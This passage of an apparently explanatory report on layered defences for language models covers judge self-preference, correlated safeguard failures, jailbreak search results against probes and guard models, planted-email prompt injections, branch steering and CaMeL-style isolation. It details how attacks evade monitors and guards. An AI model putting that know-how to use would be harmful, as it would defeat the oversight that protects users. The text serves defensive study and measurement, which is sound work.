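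Some of this correlation is justified, because good judges resemble good models, which give better answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges, but it remained statistically significant for each. They note that this doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

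*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with quality differently, by keeping the author fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open families compared pairs of answers from all four, with no model judging its own text. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen models judged them and 54.4% when the other families did, counting ties as half. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore had an advantage of 7.6 percentage points with their own judges, and the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. A simpler measure, how much more each judge favours its own family than the others, makes Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

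Familiarity may explain part of this advantage. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token from their own family as to each token from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they warn that this doesn't establish a cause.

The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, after controlling for quality. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. Builders therefore have to measure the bias in their own reviewer model instead of assuming a typical figure.

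Similarity may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that strong models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

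### How much of this applies to attacks

The studies of similar models measured ordinary judging, with no attacker. *CAREBench* (2026) is closer to a guard's work because its judges decided whether responses were acceptable on child-safety grounds. Across 7,489 decisions, it found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to reject responses from their own model family, after controlling for each judge's strictness and which model wrote the response.

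Of the experiments described here, only Khullar and colleagues' tests with planted comments and deceptive emails involved an attacker's text. That text targeted the model that acted, and nobody revised it to exploit the reviewer's leniency. The fivefold increase therefore shows that the problem can occur after a real injection, but it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

The effect sizes don't carry over directly to guards either. A slight preference can sway a judge choosing between two acceptable answers, whereas a guard checks one output against a policy. A 7-point advantage in such choices doesn't mean that a guard's miss rate will be 7 points higher for harmful outputs from its own model family.

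A hijacked model's output may also differ from what the model usually writes. If familiarity causes the leniency, it should be weak when the attacker dictates the exact text, such as an unusual command, and stronger when the attacker sets only the goal and the model writes the rest in its usual style, as with the insecure patches. None of these studies tested that prediction, but a builder could test it by sorting test attacks according to how much of the output the attacker dictated.

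### Does a model know its own faults best?

One could argue for the opposite policy. A model that often makes a certain mistake may be good at finding it, and a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found support for the second point. They used problems with checkable answers and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time.

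However, when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time. This figure is more relevant to a defence, because the reviewer matters most when the protected model has produced something bad.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of a judge's self-preference depends on authorship. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and judges often voted for that one too. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Most of the apparent favouritism came from judges' difficulty in recognising a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. This weakens the claim that models favour their own work, but it doesn't support the idea that they have special knowledge of their own faults. Some larger models, including several Qwen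 models, still showed a clear bias after the correction.

Models seem able to recognise many of their own mistakes in a new conversation. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave models code that the models themselves had written and that a formal analysis had shown to be vulnerable. The models identified the problem in 70 of 89 cases. But the experiment included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Also, no other model reviewed the same code for comparison.

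*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models still working on an answer often miss errors in their own output, though they correct identical errors that come from outside. It measured this "blind spot" at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, and a reduction of 89.3% after the researchers appended the word "Wait". This suggests that the models could recognise the errors but didn't check for them without a prompt.

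*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of reviewers. The material reviewed was 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A new Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session scored about equally on a measure that combines errors found with false reports. They found partly different errors, so one review by each caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4's ability may matter more than its coming from a different company. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from a third company, did no better than Claude.

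Song's results suggest that a same-model review in a new session can be useful, and that review by a different, weak model is no better. They don't settle whether a model is best at finding its own errors, because the errors were planted and may not be the kind that Claude makes. Attacks are harder still, since they can make a model produce something it would normally refuse, and familiarity with the model's usual mistakes may not help a reviewer catch that.

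### A test of authorship

A builder can measure leniency by giving reviewers identical outputs and changing only who appears to have written them. The outputs should come from real runs of the protected model, including runs in which a test attack hijacked it. Someone then has to label each output by its effects, such as whether private mail reached a stranger, because a model's judgment of the harm could reflect the bias being tested.

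Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protected model produced 200 harmful outputs, and each reviewer approved this many of them:

| Reviewer | Output shown as the reviewer's own earlier reply | New conversation, author hidden | New conversation, author named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected model | 48 | 30 | 31 |
| A model from another family | 21 | 19 | 20 |

The protected model approves 18 more harmful outputs when they appear as its own replies, but naming the author changes almost nothing. A builder who tested only the author label would have missed this leniency. All three versions should leave out the planted text. Otherwise the attack may fool the protected model again, and the builder couldn't tell leniency from a shared weakness to the same input.

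With the author hidden, the protected model still approves 11 more harmful outputs than the outside reviewer does. This might be leniency, or the outside reviewer might simply be better. To find out, the builder can give both reviewers 200 harmful outputs from a third model, unrelated to either. If the protected model approves 22 of those and the outsider 18, then

$$\text{leniency} = \frac{(30 - 19) - (22 - 18)}{200} = 3.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

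Chance could easily produce a difference that small with 200 outputs in each group. Detecting family effects of the size that Awuni and colleagues found may require a couple of thousand. To test for family leniency specifically, the builder should add a reviewer that is a different model from the protected model's family.

The test also needs harmless outputs from the same authors, because a reviewer that approves more of everything is less strict but not necessarily biased. Reviewers should give the same kind of verdict in the test as they will in use, usually to allow or block a single output. If they choose between two outputs, they should see each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, swapping the order reversed the choice in 55.4% of pairs, which could easily hide a modest preference for a model's own family.

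## Measuring how often layered defences fail together

Tests of transfer and leniency can show that two models share a weakness, but not how many attacks get past every layer of a defence, which a builder eventually needs to know. Builders usually hope that if one safeguard fails, others may still succeed, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens in 10% of cases, the same as with a single technique. Real defences fall somewhere between these extremes, which are so far apart that a builder has to measure how often the layers fail together.

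### The formula for two layers

Suppose two layers check the same attacks. The first misses a share $p_1$ of them and the second a share $p_2$. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and positive if the misses tend to coincide. The formula is exact for any two yes-or-no outcomes.

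If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. If the misses are unrelated, both layers miss 1% of attacks. With $\rho = 0.5$, they both miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, so a builder who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. The second layer is still worth having, because it stops 45% of the attacks the first one misses, but it would stop 90% of them if the misses were unrelated.

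$\rho$ can be misleading when the layers differ in strength. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 40%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer then adds nothing, yet $\rho$ is only 0.41. It is safer to report the share of attacks that both miss alongside the share each one misses.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work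 with one another. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of a million test cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

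*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents' 48 programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 predicted. Choosing a different agent often didn't help. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different agent systems and both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

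*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three programs, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. The groups achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. Using several models therefore helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

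These programs faced no attacker, so layers of a defence could easily do worse.

### Why separate detectors miss the same attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this research to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. They describe claims of independent failure as "rarely (if ever) correct", and their model shows how misses can coincide even when the detectors have no influence on each other. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for B. For any one attack, assume the two misses are independent. For the next, unknown attack, the chance that both miss is

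$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised. Detector A misses 2% of the plain ones and 18% of the disguised ones, or 10% on average. If detector B has the same miss rates, both miss 0.04% of plain attacks and 3.24% of disguised ones. That averages 1.64%, more than the 1% predicted by multiplying the two detectors' average miss rates. If B's rates are reversed, so that it misses 18% of plain attacks and 2% of disguised ones, both miss 0.36% of each kind, which is less than the predicted 1%.

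B misses 10% on average in both cases, so a builder can't use the average to decide which detector to buy. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. Separate measurements matter even more when an attacker can change the mix of attacks. An attacker who sends only disguised attacks doubles the joint miss rate of the first pair but gains nothing against the second.

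### Three questions about one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, brought this kind of measurement to the safeguards around a language model. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They then repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. They separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

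1. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each layer, using a new prompt for each layer?
2. Do two layers fail on the same prompt?
3. How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled system?

The formula applies only to the second question. An attacker might get a request past a text filter with one prompt and past a guard model with another. Both layers have then failed on that request, but each might have stopped the prompt that fooled the other. Answering the second question doesn't answer the third either, because an attacker can search for a prompt that passes every layer, or defeat the layers one at a time, as in McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack. Some layers also change what the later ones receive.

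The main attack was an automated search that was set up with information about which safeguard was in use and typically tried about 720 prompts per request. In a second attack, a language model used the protected model's replies to rewrite its prompts, with about 24 tries per request. The researchers ran both attacks three times against each safeguard. They also counted refusals of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

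| Safeguard | How it works | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the protected model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly check | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations from an early layer of the protected model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
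| Middle probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation check | Alters copies of the prompt and follows the majority of responses | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies both the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

### Do the same requests get through?

To answer the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard and correlated the results for each pair of safeguards. The correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model. On their own, these correlations look like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

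As a control, the researchers compared separate runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards. The correlation between two such runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, so no pair measurably exceeded the control.

Much of the overlap arises because some requests are easy to get answered in every run and others almost never work. After the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Request difficulty accounted for 83% of the overlap under a second statistical method. This resembles Knight and Leveson's suggestion that programmers' errors overlap because some parts of a program are harder than others.

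These correlations do not show that the safeguards have separate weaknesses. Most of the layers in these 15 pairs left the first attack about as successful as it was with no defence. Comparing two such layers amounts to comparing two runs against the unprotected model, so their correlation could hardly have differed much from the control. Pairs with the guard model had correlations close to zero, but only because so few attacks got past the guard that there was almost nothing to correlate.

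The result is more useful as a warning about method, because a correlation of 0.6 can appear without any safeguards. Repeating the attack once also isn't enough for a control. On Llama 2, the first two runs gave a control value of 0.504, which no pair exceeded. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it.

### Do two layers fail on the same prompt?

For the second question, the researchers collected 800 finished attack prompts and tested each one against every safeguard and against the unprotected model. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them. Their failures had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with those of the unprotected model. The prompts succeeded 73.5% of the time against either layer, so the formula gives the same rate for the two in parallel. The anomaly check blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard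 model blocked 786.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any test of how often layers fail together, because without it, two layers that do nothing can't be told apart from two that share the same flaw.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The anomaly check blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.520, so it stopped more attacks that would have worked.

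### What happens when the layers are assembled

The researchers then attacked several combinations directly. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the product of the attack's success rates against the individual layers. The second shows Alotaibi and Ahmed's prediction, which they made by counting the requests on which the attack beat every layer separately.

| Combination | Rates multiplied | Predicted from overlap | Measured | Best single layer |
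|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and perturbation check | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Multiplying the layers' individual rates gives a very poor estimate of how often they all fail together. This is partly because each rate already includes the protected model's own refusals, which are common to all the layers, so multiplying six rates counts those refusals six times.

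The overlap prediction was also too optimistic wherever the test could detect a difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but their control suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. The attack depends partly on chance. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62 the formula gives

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

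Both runs therefore succeed on only 67% of the requests. A prediction based on this overlap would be 7 points too low even if neither layer had any effect, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. With six runs, even more requests drop out of the overlap by chance. The prediction is unsafe to use, but the gap is only weak evidence that the layers interfere with one another.

None of the four pairs of layers did better than its stronger layer alone. All six layers together did better than the best single layer, letting through 57% of attacks compared with 65%. On Llama 2, the same six layers let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3% and 5.3% for the best single layer. Adding all six to the guard model on Vicuna made no measurable difference.

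### The best layer depends on the attack

The guard model cut the success rate of the first attack from 74% to 3%. The second attack, with about a thirtieth as many tries, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard (58 of 300 attempts) and 22% of the time against the unprotected model (67 of 300), so the guard may have contributed almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the guard isn't useless against the second attack because 81% of attempts failed, but that is only slightly more than the 78% that failed without it.

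The refusal prompt showed the opposite pattern, doing nothing against the first attack but cutting the second's success rate from 22% to 7%. A builder who tested only with the first attack would keep the guard and discard the prompt, while one who tested only with the second might do the reverse. The guard and prompt together might cover each other's weaknesses, like the complementary detectors in Littlewood and Strigini's model, but that pair would need its own test. The refusal prompt also caused the most refusals of harmless requests, and the second attack might succeed more often against it with more tries.

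The middle probe shows that a good score on ordinary text can mean little. It gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of the 100 undisguised harmful requests. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first attack found by searching against it. That search ran until it found prompts that passed, so the result shows that it could always find one, not that every attack evades the probe. Still, evasion seems to have been easy, since the probe blocked only 30 of the 800 shared prompts, most of which came from searches against other targets.

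Anthropic's results with probes look much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that averaging the scores of a probe and a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. But the set of attacks was fixed, and Anthropic chose the weights for the average using the same data on which it reported the result, so the comparison doesn't show how long the combination would last against someone trying to fool both.

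### The harmless requests a stack refuses

The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests, compared with 26 for the guard model alone. Adding six layers to the guard more than tripled these refusals without measurably improving protection. On a second set of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the stack refused 398.

These figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, because both sets test for excessive refusal. The unprotected model already refused 8% of the first and 16% of the second. The researchers set the adjustable thresholds so that each layer blocked about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests from JailbreakBench. A company whose users often ask about chemistry or security can't rely on a threshold set on general text.

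Shared mistakes are an advantage here, because layers that refuse the same harmless requests block fewer in total than layers that refuse different ones. Tested one at a time, the layers refused 60 of the 100 requests between them. If they had refused independently, that number would have been 81. But the assembled stack refused another 23 requests that no layer refused alone, which erased the advantage. The refusal prompt and the perturbation check change how the model answers, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes separately. A builder can find these refusals only by running harmless requests through the whole stack.

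### When the grader fails as well

All these success rates depend on a grader, a language model that classifies each response as a successful or failed attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these, 197 came from the first attack, and a second grader from another developer classified 152 of those as successful attacks.

The likely reason is that the grader's own safety training makes it refuse when it sees harmful text. It then records no result in many of the cases where the defence failed, so the evaluation itself has a shared weakness. Counting each refusal to judge as a failed attack would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points and distorted the correlations, raising the control from 0.620 to 0.685.

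A researcher then read 618 responses without seeing the graders' verdicts, and counted 494 successful attacks where the graders had counted 402. Only one person did this reading, and most of the responses were difficult cases. With the researcher's labels instead of the graders', the control was 0.594 and still no pair of safeguards exceeded it, so the main comparison doesn't depend on the graders.

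Graders can also fail by giving the wrong verdict. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared graders on 152 responses in which a model had complied with a harmful request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model detected 8 of them, while gpt-oss-20b detected 151. Miss rates depended on the kind of attack. When the attack used a fictional setting, even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model detected only 2 of 26. The same framing may have led the protected model to answer and the grader to judge the answer harmless.

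*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders erred in the other direction, overestimating how often attacks succeeded. On 6,442 human-checked responses, they performed only slightly better than chance on average. Because graders can err in either direction, a builder can't apply a standard correction. It is better to check the grader against human labels for each kind of attack, and to keep a separate record of the cases it refuses to judge.

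### Measuring layers that rarely fail

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied one stack of defences, in one order, around two small models from 2023. They tested single-message jailbreaks but no prompt injections, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for a current agent with a modern guard.

Stronger systems are also harder to measure in this way, because a layer that rarely fails produces too few failures to show whether they coincide with another layer's. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded against the unprotected model only about 15% of the time, and the control ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too wide a range for a useful comparison.

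Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks. The expected number of attacks that both miss then depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation | Both miss, of 1,000 attacks | Both miss, of 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 51 |

A test with 1,000 attacks would probably detect a correlation of 0.5 between two layers' failures. It would usually miss a correlation of 0.05, although that is enough to make joint failures six times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. The attacks also have to be genuinely different from one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard measuring strong safeguards as an open problem. For now, a builder with strong layers will learn more by having skilled people attack the whole system than by measuring correlations between its layers.

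## Reducing what defender and attacker share

A builder whose guard and protected model fail on the same attacks can choose a guard from another model family, add controls that aren't models, train the protected model against generated attacks, or make the defence harder to predict.

### Choosing a guard from another family

This option mainly reduces what the guard shares with the protected model. It can also help when an attacker develops attacks on a public model related to the protected one, because attacks that work on the public model are then less likely to fool the guard.

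The outside guard may be weaker, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protected model fails on 30% of attacks when it has no guard. A company can choose between two guards, both set to the same false positive rate. The formula for joint failures gives:

| Guard (invented figures) | Attacks the guard misses | Correlation with the protected model's failures | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
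| Same family | 5% | 0.3 | 1.5% + 3.0% = 4.5% |
| Another family | 10% | 0 | 3.0% + 0% = 3.0% |

The outside guard misses twice as many attacks as the same-family guard, but a third fewer attacks succeed with it. The example favours the outside guard, because a correlation of 0.3 is close to the maximum possible for these miss rates. At the maximum, about 0.35, every attack that the same-family guard missed would succeed.

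The advantage is also fragile. It disappears if the outside guard's misses have a correlation of about 0.11 with the protected model's failures:

$$0.03 + 0.11\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.045$$

A correlation of that size is plausible, since companies often train on overlapping data and strong models tend to make similar errors. It is also hard to measure. With 100 test attacks, chance alone typically shifts the measured correlation by about 0.1, so the company would need many more attacks to choose between these guards.

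The calculation assumes a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who drew new attacks at random from that set would need an average of about 33 tries to get past the outside guard and 22 to get past the same-family guard. An attacker who revises each attempt could need far fewer in both cases. If the outside guard is a public model and the same-family guard is private, the attacker can also practise on the outside guard without limit. That practice could easily cancel the benefit of the outside guard's lower correlation.

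There is little direct evidence on how the two kinds of guard compare against an adaptive attacker. The closest comes from *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI to write prompt injections. They trained an early version against nine defending models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so defenders can differ in their weaknesses. But the defenders were agents, not guards, and the experiment did not compare related models with unrelated ones.

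An outside guard can also be expensive to run because it can't reuse the protected model's computation as a probe does. Its supplier may also see users' messages unless the company hosts the guard itself. The company could run both guards, but users would then face false alarms from both. If the outside guard's misses were unrelated to all the other failures, only 0.45% of attacks would succeed.

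### Separating the program from untrusted data

A control that isn't a model can't share a model's training flaws. Approved-recipient lists and Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may use are simple examples. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further by deciding what an agent will do before any model reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, describes how it works:

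1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

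Suppose the user asks the office-move assistant to find the removal firm's email and send the firm's prices to a colleague. A planted email might contain an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. The email may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can't send anything, and the program contains no step that forwards private mail.

The attacker could try to corrupt a value instead. If the user had asked the assistant to send the office's floor plan to the address in the firm's email, the planted text could supply the attacker's address. The program would then run as intended but send the plan to the wrong person. The labels are meant to catch this, because they record that the address came from an untrusted email and that a stranger is not allowed to read the floor plan.

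CaMeL therefore reduces the harm from a weakness that the planning and quarantined models share. Both models might obey the same planted instruction, but the planner never reads it. For the same reason, an attacker gains less from practising on a copy of either model. The design doesn't help against jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user's request.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL on AgentDojo as a comparison for its own defence. The attack figures below are averages over five fixed attacks.

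| Agent's model and defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 33.3% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, CaMeL | 1.7% | 37% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 13.5% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CaMeL | 1.3% | 28% | 41% |

CaMeL stopped at least nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but moderately reduced the number of tasks completed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Both models in the table are small, and a stronger planner might write better programs. He and colleagues did not run an adaptive search against CaMeL, but rewording an attack should help less here than against a guard, since the attacker cannot add steps to a fixed program.

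The design works least well when the agent can't know its next step until it has read something. If the user says "do whatever the email asks", the planner can't write a useful program without seeing the email. He and colleagues attribute part of the lost usefulness to CaMeL blocking legitimate calls because they depend on what a tool returned. The policies also need careful writing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that several features of Python make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* addresses this with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs.

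Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write every branch of the plan in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. Another model then looks at the screen and chooses the branch that applies. An attacker can't add a branch, but a fake button can lead that model to choose a dangerous branch already in the plan. The researchers call this branch steering and tested redundant checks against it. Checks that use related models may still share a weakness, so the same fake button could fool them all.

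*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which limits the web requests and tool calls an agent can make. With an approved map of a website's operations, COBRA can allow one operation on the site and block another, which a list of permitted sites can't do. It can't yet check the meaning of free text or effects hidden behind a valid request. An agent that enters an unanticipated branch may also still hold permissions meant for another part of the task.

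### Training one model to attack and defend

In joint training, the developer uses a model to search for attacks on the protected model and trains the protected model to resist them before outsiders with similar models find the same attacks.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. In each role, it reasons privately before it replies. A guard model, WildGuard, then classifies the request and the answer, and training updates the one set of parameters that both roles share.

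The defender earns a reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse something harmless. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The basic objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's ways of playing, $y_A$ is the attack and $y_D$ the answer. The payoff $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a plain refusal.

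Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the defender would answer some prompt unsafely, the attacker could hold the defender's payoff to −1 by sending only that prompt. The defender could then raise its payoff to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

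The proof doesn't show that training reaches such a state, and "safe" means only that the judging model labels the answer safe. If an attack gets past both the defender and the judge, training neither rewards the attacker nor penalizes the defender. Liu and colleagues tested for this by training with another judge, Qwen3Guard. The defender improved further on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains don't depend on WildGuard alone, but this test wouldn't detect a flaw that both judges share.

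On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of a fixed set of adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 37.2%. The rate was 50.5% for a defender trained only on fixed attacks, with the same extra training on ordinary conversation. Self-RedTeam also cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each reply, from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The model therefore learned to resist more than a fixed list of attacks, but it remained easy to attack in a longer conversation.

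### Do shared parameters leave blind spots?

The proof assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. A real attacker model may never produce some kinds of attack, and when it shares its parameters with the defender, training won't expose the defender to those attacks.

Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacks, while none exceeded 30% of the self-play attacks. But the variety of the self-play attacks was equivalent to using only 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker, and most of the 35 tactics remained rare or unused.

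Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that sharing parameters between attacker and defender biases the search for attacks. Their method, AdvGame, trains the two as separate models. A model trained to be safe may refuse to write attacks, as Llama 3.1 8B did, so the team used a version of Llama with its refusals removed as the attacker. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B.

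| Training | Fixed attacks, HarmBench | Fixed attacks, WildJailbreak | PAIR | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 25.3% |

The full method did far better against most attacks, but it differs from Self-RedTeam in more than its separate parameters. Its judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, its attacker has a different goal, and it generates training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. The version in the third row is closest to Self-RedTeam. It has separate parameters and the attacker's new goal but uses numerical scores, and it improved little on HarmBench and much more on WildJailbreak. In other tests, the judge and the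 running average each made a large difference, so the effect of separating the parameters remains unclear.

Models with separate parameters can also share weaknesses. In the Qwen experiments, the attacker and defender both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-32B. The experiments could therefore miss a tactic that Qwen models rarely produce or that they all misjudge. Using an attacker and a judge from other model families would test the blind-spot argument better.

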